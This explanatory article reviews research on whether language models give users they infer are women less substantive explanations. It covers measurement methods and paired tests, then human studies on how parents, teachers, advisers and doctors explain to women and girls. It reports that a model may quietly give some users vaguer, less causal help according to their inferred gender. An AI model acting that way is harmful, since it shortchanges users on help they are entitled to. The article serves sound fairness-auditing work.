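# Do Language Models Give Less Substantive Explanations to Users They Infer Are Women?

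## What counts as a less substantive explanation, and how a difference is detected

Small changes in a request can change the answer from a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, and some of those changes carry information about the user. Researchers have begun to test whether users whom a model treats as women get explanations with fewer causes and technical terms, vaguer criticism, and more advice to be careful than users it treats as men. Models might do this because they learn from text written by people, who sometimes adjust their explanations in this way for women. The result of such a test depends a good deal on what the researcher counts as less substantive.

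*Beyond Third-Person Audits* (Abeliuk, Alarcón and colleagues, 2026) lists help with a crashing C++ program among the everyday requests whose answers might vary with the user's gender. The crash is a segmentation fault, which happens when a program tries to use memory that the operating system has not given it. Suppose two users send the same forty lines of code. The first learns that the search function returns a null pointer (an address that leads nowhere) when it finds no match, that the next line tries to read from that address, and that the operating system stops any program that does so. The second is told to run the program in a debugger, find the line where it stops, and add a check for null above that line. Both answers fix the program, but only the first explains why it crashed, and the user who received it would probably recognise the same fault in different code.

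A substantive explanation here means one that gives causes, mechanisms, specifics and correct terms, not one that is merely long, formal or friendly.

### Six properties of an answer

It helps to distinguish an explanation's length, readability, technical vocabulary, causal content, completeness and correctness. The two C++ answers differ mainly in causal content. Both are correct, and they could easily be the same length.

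Length is the easiest measure to count and probably the least informative. In *Gendered Prompting and LLM Code Review* (2026), which compared prompts by women and men, longer prompts produced longer code with more comments, but the code was no better. Length and substance are also only loosely related in prose explanations. In *ELI-Why*, Joshi, He and colleagues (2025) assembled 13,392 "why" questions and sorted the answers into mechanistic ones, which describe how something comes about, and functional ones, which give its purpose. For example, a mechanistic answer to why pollen sheds is that the tips of the anthers dry out, while a functional answer is that shedding lets the plant reproduce. GPT-4, given no instruction about the audience, averaged about five sentences per answer and gave a mechanism 59% of the time. The snippets above Google's search results averaged 2.3 sentences and gave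 a mechanism 65% of the time.

An answer can use technical vocabulary without explaining a cause or being true. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024) reproduces the answers that an unfinished version of OpenAI's GPT-4o mini gave to the bare question "What is 44:4". For a user named Anthony, the answer was about the ratio of chromosomes to crossovers in genetic algorithms. The finished model gave a shorter, plainer and far more useful answer, that 44 divided by 4 equals 11.

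Completeness means that the answer covers what the person needs for the task. Researchers can check it against a list of required points, or have a judge model (a language model that compares or scores another model's answers) rate it. Abeliuk and colleagues had two judge models score answers on two separate scales from 1 to 5. Technicality measured how specialised the language was, and helpfulness measured whether the answer gave concrete steps and left no gaps. The steps-only C++ answer could score high on helpfulness and low on technicality. On 198 answers that people also rated, the judges' scores correlated with the average human score at 0.56 for technicality and 0.42 for helpfulness, so neither judge is precise. Eloundou and colleagues found a larger mismatch in one pair of answers about a grammar mistake. GPT-4o rated one answer as certain to be the one in simpler language, but 55%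 of the human preference went to the other.

A plainer answer may also be the better one. In a second experiment, Joshi and colleagues counted an explanation as informative only if it introduced a concept new to the reader and connected with something the reader already knew. One explanation of the blue sky relied on the "solar zenith angle" without defining it, so a reader with high-school physics would get little from it. The same reader would learn nothing new from a remark that sunlight bounces off bits of air. Among participants with graduate degrees in physics, only 19% of the questions had a GPT-4 explanation that was both informative and written for their level. How much substance an answer has therefore depends partly on the reader, which makes it hard to score answers without considering who they are for.

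### What readability formulas measure

Many studies in this field nonetheless rely on two formulas that need no reader. The older, Reading Ease, dates from the early 1940s. Flesch, in *How to Write Plain English*, gives the recipe: count the words, sentences and syllables in a passage, then compute

Reading Ease = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words ÷ sentences) − 84.6 × (syllables ÷ words)

High scores mean easy text. Flesch put comics at 92, *Time* at 52 and the *Harvard Law Review* at 32. The other formula, the Flesch-Kincaid grade level, turns the same counts into an American school grade, so that a high number means hard text. Kincaid, Fishburne and colleagues (1975), in *Derivation of New Readability Formulas*, fitted it to the results of 531 US Navy personnel who filled in missing words in passages from Navy training manuals:

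Grade level = 0.39 × (words ÷ sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables ÷ words) − 15.59

Joshi and colleagues give two short answers to why the sky is blue, one for a high-school student and one for a physics graduate. The first has 7 words and 11 syllables. Its Reading Ease is 206.835 − 7.105 − 132.943, or 66.8, and its grade level is 2.73 + 18.54 − 15.59, or 5.7. The table also includes the second answer and an invented sentence about a program that crashes because it calls itself endlessly.

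| Sentence | Words | Syllables | Reading Ease | Grade level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunlight scatters when it hits air molecules. | 7 | 11 | 66.8 | 5.7 |
| Selective scattering is proportional to the inverse fourth power of wavelength. | 11 | 21 | 34.2 | 11.2 |
| The stack hit its guard page. | 6 | 6 | 116.1 | −1.5 |

The last sentence states a real cause in correct terms, but it means nothing to a beginner and scores as easier than any school text. *How Readable Is the Information*, a study of documents from British health and social care regulators, warns about this kind of jargon made of short words. The calculation does not include causal content, so Flesch's own example "John has a profound affection for Mary", which also has 7 words and 11 syllables, gets the same score as the sentence about sunlight.

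The grades are also only approximate. Flesch's conversion table puts a score of 66.8 in the eighth or ninth grade, about three grades above the Navy formula's result for the same sentence, and Kincaid and colleagues considered readability formulas accurate only to within one grade. *Readability Reconsidered* (Belem, Glenn and colleagues, 2025) compared such measures with human judgements in five collections of English text. The rank correlation for Reading Ease ranged from 0.32 to 0.58 in absolute value, where 1 is perfect agreement. A simple count of difficult words did slightly better on average, and judge models did best, at up to 0.73. When people explained why a text suited a given school level, they mentioned terminology most often, but also examples, depth of detail and topic.

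Researchers also disagree about which direction is good. *It's How You Ask* (Van Koevering and Field, 2026) uses word counts, average word length and both formulas as measures of complexity, and treats shorter, easier answers as a possible disadvantage to the user. In *StabilityBench* (2026), the readability score rises as answers get shorter and plainer. One of its components is 1 − (grade level / 12), which gives the physics graduate's sentence 0.06 and the high-school student's 0.53. The same gap between women's and men's answers would count as harm under one scheme and as a benefit under the other, so interpreting it requires reading the answers.

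The size of a difference also matters. Studies often report it as Cohen's d, the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread within each group. By convention, a d of 0.2 is small, and two groups of answers that differ by that much overlap almost entirely. When Joshi and colleagues explicitly asked GPT-4 to write for elementary-school readers and then for graduates, average Reading Ease fell from 53.8 to 34.7, with a spread of about 14.5, so d was roughly 1.3.

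### Fairness toward the user, and cues to gender

Most research on algorithmic bias concerns people whom a system judges or describes, such as loan applicants, defendants and job candidates. Eloundou and colleagues call this third-person fairness. First-person fairness is fairness toward the chatbot's user. Third-person fairness applies when a recruiter asks a chatbot to rank a woman's CV, and first-person fairness applies when she asks it to help her write the CV. As Abeliuk and colleagues point out, a model could pass every third-person test and still give women less technical tutoring.

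Giving users different answers is not always unfair. Eloundou and colleagues note that adapting to demographic associations might serve the average user better, but that nobody can reliably infer a person's demographic group from a name. Some details, such as "VP of Strategy at a consulting firm", signal a user's status but also help show which answer would be useful. Gender has no comparable bearing on how to explain a null pointer, so technical requests make cleaner tests than, for example, requests for health advice.

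An explicit cue is a direct sign of gender, such as a first name or the statement "I am a woman". An implicit cue is indirect, such as writing style, topic or occupation. Only the statement gives the user's gender directly. The model must still infer gender from a name, and it can get this wrong. For example, Andrea is among the women's names that Abeliuk and colleagues used in Chile, but it is a man's name in Italy. Names also suggest class and ethnicity. Abeliuk and colleagues class names as implicit for such reasons, so "explicit" and "implicit" can mean different things in different studies.

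Explicitly mentioning a group can trigger safeguards that a subtler cue does not, and *Benchmarking Educational LLMs with Analytics* (2025), a study of feedback on essays, found less bias overall when gender information was explicit than when it was implicit. Using writing style as the cue adds a complication called mirroring, in which a model copies the request's style into its answer regardless of what it infers about the user.

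### The paired test

In the standard method, the paired test, researchers send a model the same request twice, changing only the gender cue, and compare the answers. The method comes from field experiments on hiring. In the best known of these, which Eloundou and colleagues cite, economists sent fictitious job applications, and those with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than those with distinctly Black-sounding names.

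For the C++ case, a researcher would keep the request and the code the same word for word and change only the name in an opening sentence, such as "My name is Carolina" or "My name is Rodrigo." When the cue is writing style, the wording has to change, so the two versions can match only in meaning. Each version then goes into a fresh conversation. Abeliuk and colleagues used ten women's and ten men's names, all class-neutral, so that the quirks of one name would not be mistaken for an effect of gender. Eloundou and colleagues, whose large study at OpenAI varied only the user's name, used only the first message of each chat, because what a user writes next depends on the first answer.

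Scoring comes next, and the scorer should not know who received which answer. When Eloundou and colleagues told GPT-4o which answer had gone to which group, it labelled nearly any difference a harmful stereotype, and often did so again after they swapped the groups. So they hid the groups and showed it every pair in both orders. The researcher then averages the differences over many requests and tests whether chance could explain the result. Abeliuk and colleagues advise choosing the measures beforehand, because anyone who tries enough measures will find one that shows a gap.

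Casual demonstrations leave out repetition. A chatbot normally picks each word partly at random, so the same user can send the same request twice and get different answers. Eloundou and colleagues give the example of a model that suggests education projects half the time and engineering projects half the time, whatever the user's name. A quarter of all pairs of answers will then show education for the woman and engineering for the man, which looks like a stereotype, and another quarter will show the reverse. Eloundou and colleagues subtract the rate of the second kind of pair from the rate of the first, which here leaves zero.

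The same subtraction recovers a real gap. Suppose the model includes the mechanism in 60% of its answers to Rodrigo and 50% of its answers to Carolina. He gets it and she does not in 0.6 × 0.5, or 30%, of pairs; she gets it and he does not in 0.5 × 0.4, or 20%. In general, with rates m for the man and w for the woman,

m(1 − w) − w(1 − m) = m − w

so the difference between the two kinds of pair equals the difference in rates, in this case 10 percentage points. A single pair could never show that. Even with 100 answers to each version, chance alone typically shifts the measured gap by about 7 points, and it takes around 1,000 answers to bring that down to 2. A screenshot of two unequal answers is therefore very weak evidence, and so is a screenshot of two equal ones.

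Other studies handled the randomness differently. Abeliuk and colleagues set the temperature, which controls it, to zero and used many names and requests to provide variety. *Benchmarking Educational LLMs with Analytics* measured the noise directly by submitting the same 300 essays again with no change of gender and recording how much the feedback still changed. With very large samples, however, even trivial differences can pass a statistical test. Eloundou and colleagues note that with tens of thousands of requests, a difference of less than one percentage point can be statistically significant, though no user would notice it.

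### How developers build a chatbot

A paired test can show that a gap exists without showing where it came from, and the gap could have arisen at any of several stages of training. Developers begin with pretraining, in which they adjust a model's internal numbers until it predicts the next word well across an enormous body of text. The pretrained model can continue a passage but may not follow an instruction. Next, in supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model on example answers. In reinforcement learning, the model generates answers, people or other models score them, and training makes the preferred kinds of answer more likely. The last two stages are called post-training. The answer about chromosomes came from a version of GPT-4o mini that had gone through supervised fine-tuning but not yet reinforcement learning.

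Any of these stages could introduce a gap or remove one. Pretraining text includes many explanations that people wrote for women and for men, example answers reflect the habits of the people who wrote them, and scorers have preferences about tone and detail. According to Abeliuk and colleagues, it is an open problem which stage, or combination of stages, makes answers vary with the user.

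## How parents and teachers explain science to girls and boys

The best-known evidence that people explain less to girls is *Parents Explain More Often to Boys Than to Girls* (Crowley, Callanan and colleagues, 2001), a study of families filmed at 18 hands-on science exhibits in a California children's museum. Parents explained something in 29% of interactions with boys but only 9% with girls, although they told girls how to work the exhibits about as often as they told boys. The two answers about the crashing C++ program differed in much the same way, since one gave the cause and the other gave only the steps.

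Later researchers have found smaller gaps, gaps only with certain parents or activities, no gap, and occasionally a gap in girls' favour. Language models learn mostly from written text, so this research on parents and teachers can't predict what a chatbot will do. It does show what explaining less to girls looks like in people, and how hard it is to measure.

### What the museum study measured

Crowley and colleagues recorded families with cameras and wireless microphones on 26 days over two and a half years. They asked parents for consent at the entrance, and more than 90% agreed. They had no other contact with the parents. Each recording covered one child's visit to one exhibit, typically about a minute and a half, and each family counted only once. To keep the comparison simple, the researchers excluded 39 families in which boys and girls used an exhibit together. That left 298 families,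 185 with boys and 113 with girls. The youngest child in each was between one and eight years old.

The researchers then sorted what the parents said. An explanation could connect a cause with its effect, as when a parent at a hand-cranked generator said, "When you turn that fast, it makes more electricity." It could also relate what the child saw to a general principle, or draw an analogy, such as comparing a film of withering bean sprouts with the plants the family had forgotten to water. When giving directions, parents told the child what to do ("Put your hands on those sensors") without saying why. When talking about evidence, they pointed out something to see, hear or touch ("There's the crankshaft!"). One conversation could contain all of these.

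| Parents' talk | Interactions with boys | Interactions with girls |
|---|---|---|
| Any explanation | 29% | 9% |
| Causal connection | 22% | 4% |
| General principle | 3% | 5% |
| Analogy | 6% | 3% |
| Directions | 66% | 60% |
| Talk about evidence | 66% | 57% |

Almost the whole gap is in causal connections. The differences in directions and in talk about evidence both favoured boys but were not statistically significant, though a sample this size could easily miss a modest difference. The percentages also record only whether a parent explained at all during the visit, so they cannot show whether boys heard longer or better explanations.

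The 29% and 9% correspond to about 53 families with boys and 10 with girls. Chance would very rarely produce so large a gap, but ten families are too few to estimate the ratio precisely. A standard calculation from these counts gives a 95% confidence interval for the ratio of roughly 1.7 to 6. The data are therefore almost as consistent with a ratio below two as with one much larger than the "three times" that people usually quote.

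The gap was widest when children were with their fathers, but it also appeared when they were with their mothers. When both parents were present, the difference was in the same direction but not statistically significant. The gap appeared in all three age groups, including children aged one to three, who can hardly have shown much scientific talent or interest for their parents to respond to.

### Whether boys asked for more

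Crowley and colleagues tested whether parents explain more to boys because boys ask more questions. They checked whether each child had asked a question of any kind shortly before the parent's first explanation. Only 8% of the boys and 6% of the girls had done so in the preceding 10 seconds, and 15% of the boys and 13% of the girls had in the preceding minute.

The girls' figures are rough because so few girls heard an explanation, but the boys' figures are enough to show that boys' questions do not account for the whole gap. If one discarded every boy who had asked anything in the previous minute and kept all the girls, parents would still have explained to boys in about 24% of interactions, against 9% for girls. Boys and girls also behaved similarly in other respects. Boys started the visit to the exhibit in 78% of their interactions and girls in 74%, nearly all the children worked the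 exhibit themselves, and boys and girls stayed for about the same time once the researchers set aside 13 unusually long visits.

This is good evidence against questions as the cause, but the parents' attitudes are not the only remaining explanation. A child can invite an explanation by looking puzzled or by trying the same thing again, and the researchers did not code such behaviour. The children also chose which exhibits to visit. If more boys went to the generator and more girls to the soap bubbles, the difference in exhibits could explain part of the gap. A paired test would avoid this problem, but no one can run one on families. The coders worked from videotape and could presumably tell boys from girls, which may have affected their judgements.

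There are other reasons to interpret the gap cautiously. All the families had chosen to visit the same museum. Most of the explanations were only a few words long, and Crowley and colleagues call them "explanatoids". They also did not test what the children learned, so the suggestion that parents may be contributing to a later gap in scientific literacy is a hypothesis that the study did not examine.

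### Giving every family the same task

Researchers can remove the effect of children's choices by assigning the activities. Tenenbaum and Leaper (2003), in *Parent-Child Conversations About Science*, visited 52 children at home, half in sixth grade (average age about 11) and half in eighth (about 13). Each child did four tasks with the mother and four with the father on separate occasions. Each set included a biology task about taste or touch, a physics task that involved floating a needle on water or making raisins bob up and down, a computer game, and, for comparison, a discussion of a social dilemma.

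Tenenbaum and Leaper counted causal explanations, conceptual questions and scientific terms, and added them together as "cognitively demanding" speech. For example, when one boy's needle sank, his father asked if he knew why, then told him the soap had changed the surface tension of the water. The table gives the average number of such remarks per task.

| Task | Fathers with daughters | Fathers with sons | Mothers with daughters | Mothers with sons |
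|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 1.04 | 2.19 | 2.00 | 2.12 |
| Physics | 4.31 | 8.04 | 5.88 | 3.23 |
| Computer game | 6.15 | 6.92 | 6.12 | 6.85 |
| Social dilemma | 6.08 | 4.73 | 6.46 | 5.96 |

Only the fathers' gap in physics was significant. It is fairly large, with a Cohen's d of about 0.56, but it is one of eight comparisons. The mothers' gap in the same task was in the opposite direction. Daughters heard about 10.2 such remarks in physics from both parents combined and sons about 11.3, so a child who did one physics task with each parent would have heard nearly the same number whether they were a girl or a boy.

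The fathers were probably not responding to real differences in ability. Girls and boys had almost identical science grades, at least among the 63% whose teachers returned the forms. They also did not differ significantly in their own interest in science. Yet their parents rated sons as more interested than daughters (6.13 against 5.04 on a seven-point scale) and thought daughters found science harder. Tenenbaum and Leaper tested whether fathers' beliefs about their child's interest explained the gap in the fathers' speech. Controlling for those beliefs reduced the share of the variation associated with the child's gender from 8% to 3%. That drop is consistent with the beliefs explaining the gap, but the sample was too small to confirm it.

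Leech (2024), in *Family science capital moderates gender differences in parent–child scientific conversation*, studied younger children in a similar way. Seventy US parents, 62 of them mothers, played with their four- or five-year-olds for five minutes with a balance scale and five with an electrical circuit toy. Leech counted words connected with scientific reasoning and checked each in context, so that "even" counted in "Are the sides even now?" but not in "Are you even looking at this?" After adjusting for how much everyone talked, parents used about 17.5 such words per activity with girls and 21.6 with boys, roughly 20% fewer with girls. Girls and boys used about the same number themselves (3.93 and 3.90 on average), so boys were not prompting their parents by using more of these words.

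The size of the gap varied. With the circuit toy, parents used about a third fewer science words with girls, while with the scale there was no significant difference. The gap also depended on what Leech calls science capital, a survey score that combines parents' knowledge of science, how much they see themselves as science people, and how often they talk about science with others. Parents well below the average score used about 39% fewer science words with girls, and parents at the average used 22% fewer. Among parents well above the average, the gap disappeared.

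Both research teams found the gap in the physical sciences, which people often regard as a male field. The earlier study found no such gap among mothers, but Leech found one in a sample made up almost entirely of mothers. The difference may be due to the children's ages or to what each study measured. Leech counted vocabulary, and a parent can use the word "balance" many times without explaining why one side of the scale goes down.

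An experiment with a construction toy bears more directly on the distinction between explaining and instructing. In *Gendered Packaging of a STEM Toy Influences Children's Play*, Coyle and Liben (2020) gave 61 mothers and their five-year-olds a mechanical toy in packaging randomly chosen to be aimed at either girls ("GoldieBlox") or boys ("BobbyBlox"). Mothers who received the boys' version built more with the pieces while preparing to play. Once the children joined in, mothers of sons built more, and mothers of daughters spent more of the time reading aloud the story that came with the instructions.

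Coyle and Liben also tested what the children learned. Girls understood the toy's belt drive better after playing with the boys' version, and boys after playing with the girls' version. Mothers of daughters did less building, but there was no simple rule about who learned more. The study randomly assigned only the packaging, so the packaging's effects are better established than those of the child's gender.

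### How well the threefold gap has held up

The study closest to a large replication of the museum study found no gender gap. In *Exploration, Explanation, and Parent-Child Interaction in Museums*, Callanan, Legare and colleagues (2020) recorded 325 families playing with gears at museums in Rhode Island, Texas and California. The California site, the Children's Discovery Museum of San Jose, had also helped with the 2001 study, and Maureen Callanan worked on both. On average, about 22% of what parents said was causal talk. This proportion rose slightly with the child's age and with the parents' education and income, but was not significantly related to the child's gender.

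With 325 families, the study would almost always have detected a difference as large as the one Crowley and colleagues reported, which is equivalent to a correlation of about 0.24 between a child's gender and hearing an explanation.

However, Callanan and colleagues defined causal talk much more broadly, including remarks such as "It's stuck" and "The gears have ridges", which the earlier researchers would probably have classed as talk about evidence. Such descriptions, and questions asking for them, made up about 70% of the causal talk they counted. Only about 10% were statements that one thing causes another, such as "When you turn this gear, it makes this gear spin". A gap in these causal explanations could therefore be hidden in the total. The 2001 gap would also have been hard to see if the researchers had combined explanations with everything else parents said about the exhibits.

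Callanan and colleagues found some evidence that parents' causal talk matters. When parents talked about causes while a child was still connecting the gears, the child was more likely to test the finished machine by spinning it. Causal talk during or after the spinning had no such association. Children who explored in this systematic way also did better on later tests of causal thinking about gears. Boys explored more systematically than girls, even though parents' causal talk did not differ between them.

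Findings on spatial language, which is related to science talk but is not explanation, are just as inconsistent. *Parents' spatial talk to boys and girls in museum settings* (Umansky and Callanan, 2024) compared 194 families at four exhibits, including 50 from the gear exhibit in San Jose. Boys and girls heard similar amounts of spatial language overall. Boys heard more words for location and direction, such as "under" and "left" (21.5 on average against 16.3), but not more words for size and shape. An earlier study of families at home found a gap for size and shape but not for location. Umansky and Callanan also describe a study in which mothers used more spatial language with boys than with girls in preschool, but more with girls than with boys in kindergarten and first grade. Because the type of word and even the direction of the gap vary between studies, some of the differences are probably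 due to chance.

Some findings closer to science explanation also favour girls. Umansky and Callanan cite a study in which parents reading a book about physical science used more science-teaching talk with young daughters than with sons, though a book about life science produced no difference. Ocular, Kelly and colleagues note in *Contributions of naturalistic parent-child conversations to children’s science learning during informal learning* (2022) that some researchers have found parents give daughters more elaborate accounts when reminiscing, while others have found no difference. Girls may therefore hear more detail than boys in activities built around stories and conversation, and less in those built around apparatus, although none of these studies compared the two kinds of activity directly.

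Leech's review of earlier work on science talk lists five studies that favour boys, four that found no significant difference and one that favours girls. This count is crude because a small study can easily miss a real gap, and a study that finds a striking difference is easier to publish than one that finds none. A meta-analysis would be better because it pools the measurements rather than counting studies. The closest one, *Moderators of Gender Effects on Parents’ Talk to Their Children*, compares only how much mothers talked to daughters and sons and how supportive or directive that talk was, so it cannot show whether girls and boys receive different explanations.

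Taken together, the studies suggest that some parents explain physical science more to boys, but that the average gap is probably modest and depends heavily on the activity and the family. The threefold figure is a poor general estimate of how parents treat sons and daughters, because Leech's average corresponds to a ratio of about 1.2 and the largest later sample showed no reliable difference. Leech suggests that differences in science capital may explain why the findings conflict. That is plausible for her own sample, but Crowley and colleagues did not measure science capital, so we don't know whether it was unusually low among the families they filmed. Parents may also have changed in the nearly twenty years between the two San Jose studies.

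### Teachers

Classroom research usually measures how teachers divide their attention among pupils. *Differential teacher attention to boys and girls* (Beaman, 2006) reviews this research and describes Alison Kelly's 1988 meta-analysis of more than 80 studies. Kelly found that girls took part in 44% of classroom interactions, so in a class with equal numbers of girls and boys, boys would take part in about 1.3 times as many as girls. Girls received less criticism and less instruction than boys. The overall pattern held for male and female teachers, although men gave girls less attention than women did.

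Such a gap could arise without any preference on the teacher's part if boys put their hands up more and the teacher calls only on pupils who do. Crowley and colleagues cite a 1998 study of classroom questioning as evidence that volunteering explains at least part of the difference. In Kelly's analysis, however, girls volunteered to answer as often as boys or slightly more often, and still had the smaller share of interactions. Volunteering may matter in some classrooms, but it does not seem to account for the general pattern. It is also impossible to tell from the averages whether a teacher chose a boy over a girl whose hand was up or was answering a boy who had called out.

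*Gendered Teacher-Student Classroom Interactions, Student Sense of Equity and Student Achievement* describes the evidence on positive feedback as contradictory. Classroom observers have argued that boys receive more negative feedback because they are disruptive, while pupils perceive a bias against boys. It is also unclear which boys are criticized. If a few receive most of the reprimands, a typical boy and a typical girl in the same class may be treated much the same.

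Kelly found that boys were criticised more than girls for their academic work as well as for their behaviour. Disruption is a less convincing explanation for the academic criticism, and a pupil can learn more about the subject from a comment on a wrong answer than from a reprimand for talking.

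## How adults explain, advise and criticise when the listener is a woman

Researchers have studied how people treat adult women in work feedback, career advice, financial advice and medical consultations. Some of these studies allow a more direct comparison than the museum recordings of parents, because a man and a woman made the same request. Together, the results do not show that people generally explain less to women. In different experiments, women got gentler criticism, more warnings about long working hours, and riskier investment advice. In medicine, most of the evidence shows either no difference or more discussion with women.

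### Feedback on work

Feedback is inflated if it is better than the evaluator's honest opinion, which outsiders rarely know. The psychologists Lily Jampol and Vivian Zayas therefore compared feedback with a benchmark of truthful evaluation, in experiments summarised in *Women are told more white lies in evaluations than men* (2020). In the first experiment, participants learned about an employee who had performed poorly and had then heard either fairly truthful or less truthful feedback. When asked to guess the employee's gender, they overwhelmingly assumed that the employees who had heard the less truthful feedback were women. According to HRM Online's *Women receive ‘kinder’ feedback at work (and it’s hurting their careers)*, participants who assumed this also thought that the employee was less confident and that the manager saw her as warmer. These answers show how people expect managers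 to behave, and managers may behave differently.

In the second experiment, which tested behaviour, 68 university students gave marks and comments directly to a male and a female writer. They inflated their feedback to the woman. The sample was small, and students grading a stranger have less at stake than a manager who will have to work with the person afterwards. A higher mark also need not mean less information, since an evaluator can round a grade up and still list every error. Inflation is therefore distinct from feedback withholding, which means giving praise or general remarks in place of specific criticism the person could use.

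Employers seldom let outsiders read their internal reviews, so Sheppard and colleagues looked for the same inflation in published ones. Their 2024 study, as described by Washington State University, analysed three years of *Rolling Stone* reviews of solo artists and found that critics spent more words praising women than praising men whose albums had the same star rating. PsyPost's *New research sheds light on why women receive less critical performance feedback* puts the difference at 10%. But the extra praise might have been accurate. If critics gave women fewer stars than their albums deserved, a woman's three-star album would on average be better than a man's. The critics were also writing for readers, not for the musicians.

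Correll, Weisshaar and colleagues (2020), in *Inside the Black Box of Organizational Life*, used real reviews from a Fortune 500 technology company, including managers' comments and numerical ratings. The bigger gender differences were in comments on personality, future potential and who was exceptional, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business' *The Language of Gender Bias in Performance Reviews*. The researchers expect such differences wherever a company leaves its criteria vague, whatever the manager's gender. But the women and men at the company did different work, which may explain some of the differences in wording. Comments on personality and potential also have little to do with whether a manager explained what was wrong with a piece of work.

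Of the feedback studies, *Taking the Time* (Nelson, Brewer and colleagues, 2023) comes closest to measuring substance. It analysed 33,456 evaluations from medical training, which supervisors had written and scored at the time of the work. Female supervisors gave more thorough and helpful feedback than male supervisors. Female trainees were less likely than male trainees to receive a meaningful evaluation, and *Who gets feedback, who gives it*, from the Institute for Gender and the Economy, notes that this was so whether a man or a woman supervised them. The number of evaluations is a great strength, but, as at the technology company, the women and men were not assigned identical work. The result does fit Kelly's finding that teachers criticised girls' academic work less than boys'.

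### Career advice

*Informed Choices* (Gallen and Wasserman, 2026) reports the strongest experiment on adults, in which real students sent career questions to strangers on a professional networking site. The researchers wrote the messages and asked the students to remove nearly everything from their profiles except a name, university, subject and dates of study. They also gave every student the same profile photograph, of a university building. They then randomly assigned each professional a male or female student and a question. The final sample was 76 students and 7,367 professionals in finance, management consulting, law and data science.

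About 12% of the professionals replied. The table shows what changed with the student's gender.

| Question | Messages sent | Difference by gender |
|---|---|---|
| What are the pros and cons of this field? | 3,530 | Equal reply rates; 6.7% of replies to men mentioned work/life balance, and about 15.4% of replies to women |
| Is work/life balance a concern? | 1,763 | Women 3.7 percentage points more likely to get a reply |
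| Is competitive culture a concern? | 1,776 | None |
| How many billable hours does a large law firm require? | 298 | Women got 80% more replies, but the result was not consistently significant |

Women received more information here, at least about working hours. Professionals were 28% more likely to answer women than men who asked directly about work/life balance, and the answers women and men received did not differ meaningfully. This is evidence against the idea that people generally tell women less.

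The broad question is more revealing because the professionals chose what to talk about. Their replies to women and men were about the same length, so the extra remarks about hours probably replaced something else. Gallen and Wasserman found few other differences in content, though professionals were less likely to offer women advice or to mention their own qualifications. Other students rated the replies that mentioned work/life balance, and judged that more than three-quarters would make a typical student more worried about it and only 3% would make one less worried.

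The main result rests on few replies for such a large experiment. Only about a tenth of the 3,530 professionals answered the broad question, and about 11% of those answers, or roughly 40, mentioned work/life balance. The true increase could easily be somewhat smaller or larger than a doubling. The researchers also saw only the first reply in each exchange, and all the students came from one university.

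It is unclear whether hearing more about working hours helped or hurt the women. The information was relevant, and young people may underestimate how much they will have to give up later for a demanding job. But men had at least as much use for it. When Gallen and Wasserman asked students how they would divide fifteen minutes with a professional, men gave 14% of the time to work/life balance and women 10%.

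The warnings can also change people's plans. In a separate experiment, more than 400 students read a description of management consulting, either with or without a passage on its long hours and travel. Women who read the passage rated their chance of attending a workshop on entering the field nearly 9 percentage points lower than women who didn't, and were almost 10 points less likely to prefer a top firm to a smaller one with lower pay and shorter hours. Men responded less, especially in their choice of firm. These were survey answers, and the students may have acted differently when real jobs were on offer.

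### Financial advice

For *Do Women Receive Worse Financial Advice?*, Bhattacharya, Kumar and colleagues (2024) had trained men and women visit financial advisers in Hong Kong and pose as new clients saving for retirement. All had the same amount to invest and the same goal. Each followed a script that conveyed high or low confidence, high or low risk tolerance, and a plan to stay in Hong Kong or move abroad. They made 463 visits to 65 firms in 2018 and 2019.

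Financial advice is usually hard to judge because a good portfolio depends on the client, so the researchers counted only advice that would be poor for anybody. Recommending only individual risky securities, such as shares in three companies, exposes the client to risks that a fund would reduce without lowering the expected return. Recommending only Hong Kong securities has a similar drawback.

| Firm | Recommended only | To women | To men |
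|---|---|---|---|
| Financial planners | Individual risky securities | 36.8% | 13.5% |
| Financial planners | Hong Kong securities | 44.7% | 24.3% |
| Securities firms | Individual risky securities | 42.6% | 39.3% |
| Securities firms | Hong Kong securities | 43.1% | 36.1% |

The gap at financial planners is large but imprecisely estimated, because only 75 of the visits were to planners. The top row of the table compares 14 of 38 women with 5 of 37 men, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 4 to 42 percentage points. Neither gap at the securities firms was statistically significant.

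Different people played the women and the men, so this was also not quite a paired test. The women were on average three years older, less educated and less wealthy, and more of them had never traded shares. An adviser might have noticed some of these differences, but when Bhattacharya and colleagues adjusted for them, the gap in risky recommendations grew to 29 points.

These planners steered women towards more risk, so we shouldn't assume that advisers are always more cautious with women. In an earlier undercover study that Bhattacharya and colleagues cite, advisers discouraged women from buying actively managed or international funds and encouraged them to hold more liquid assets, which sounds more like caution. At a German bank, advisers were more likely to recommend the bank's own high-cost funds to women. If these results have anything in common, it is that women got different products,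 and none of the studies measured how well the adviser explained the choice. Bhattacharya and colleagues also mention older reports that advisers spend less time with women and offer them fewer products, yet women report being more satisfied with their advisers than men are. If that is right, asking women whether they are happy with an explanation would not reveal that they had been told less.

### Medicine

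Doctors seem to explain little to any patient. In 1985 Waitzkin analysed 336 recorded consultations and found that doctors spent little time giving information, overestimated that time, and underestimated how much their patients wanted to know. The amount of information varied with the patient's sex, age, social class, education and prognosis, and with how long doctor and patient had known each other. Women also tend to ask doctors more questions than men do. Researchers therefore cannot easily separate the effect of a patient's gender from these other factors using recordings of ordinary consultations.

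*Patient gender and physician practice style* randomly assigned 509 new patients to 105 primary care physicians, so women could not, for instance, have chosen more talkative doctors. Video recordings showed no significant difference between women's and men's visits in length or in the number of things the doctor and patient did. Women's visits did include more preventive care and more discussion of how treatments had worked. This counts against the view that doctors tell women less, although the women may have prompted some of the discussion.

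In a 2026 experiment, *Gender bias in the clinical reasoning steps of medical students*, students examined male and female actors who had learned to present the same illness. The students received higher communication ratings with the women. Yet when they reported on the case afterwards, they mentioned anxiety and fatigue for 49.1% of the women and 24.0% of the men. They were also less likely to describe the women's weight loss (65.5% against 82.0%), though this difference fell just short of statistical significance. The researchers compared many items, so some of these differences could be due to chance. Still, the results suggest that students can communicate well with a woman and yet report the same symptoms differently.

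An older experiment is even closer to the paired tests that researchers run on language models. Colameco, Becker and Simpson (1983) sent physicians written descriptions of a patient with a headache and another with abdominal pain, varying only the nouns and pronouns that showed the patient's gender. The 120 physicians who replied judged the women to be more emotional, but no less ill and no less genuine in their complaints. The study doesn't show what the physicians would have told these patients.

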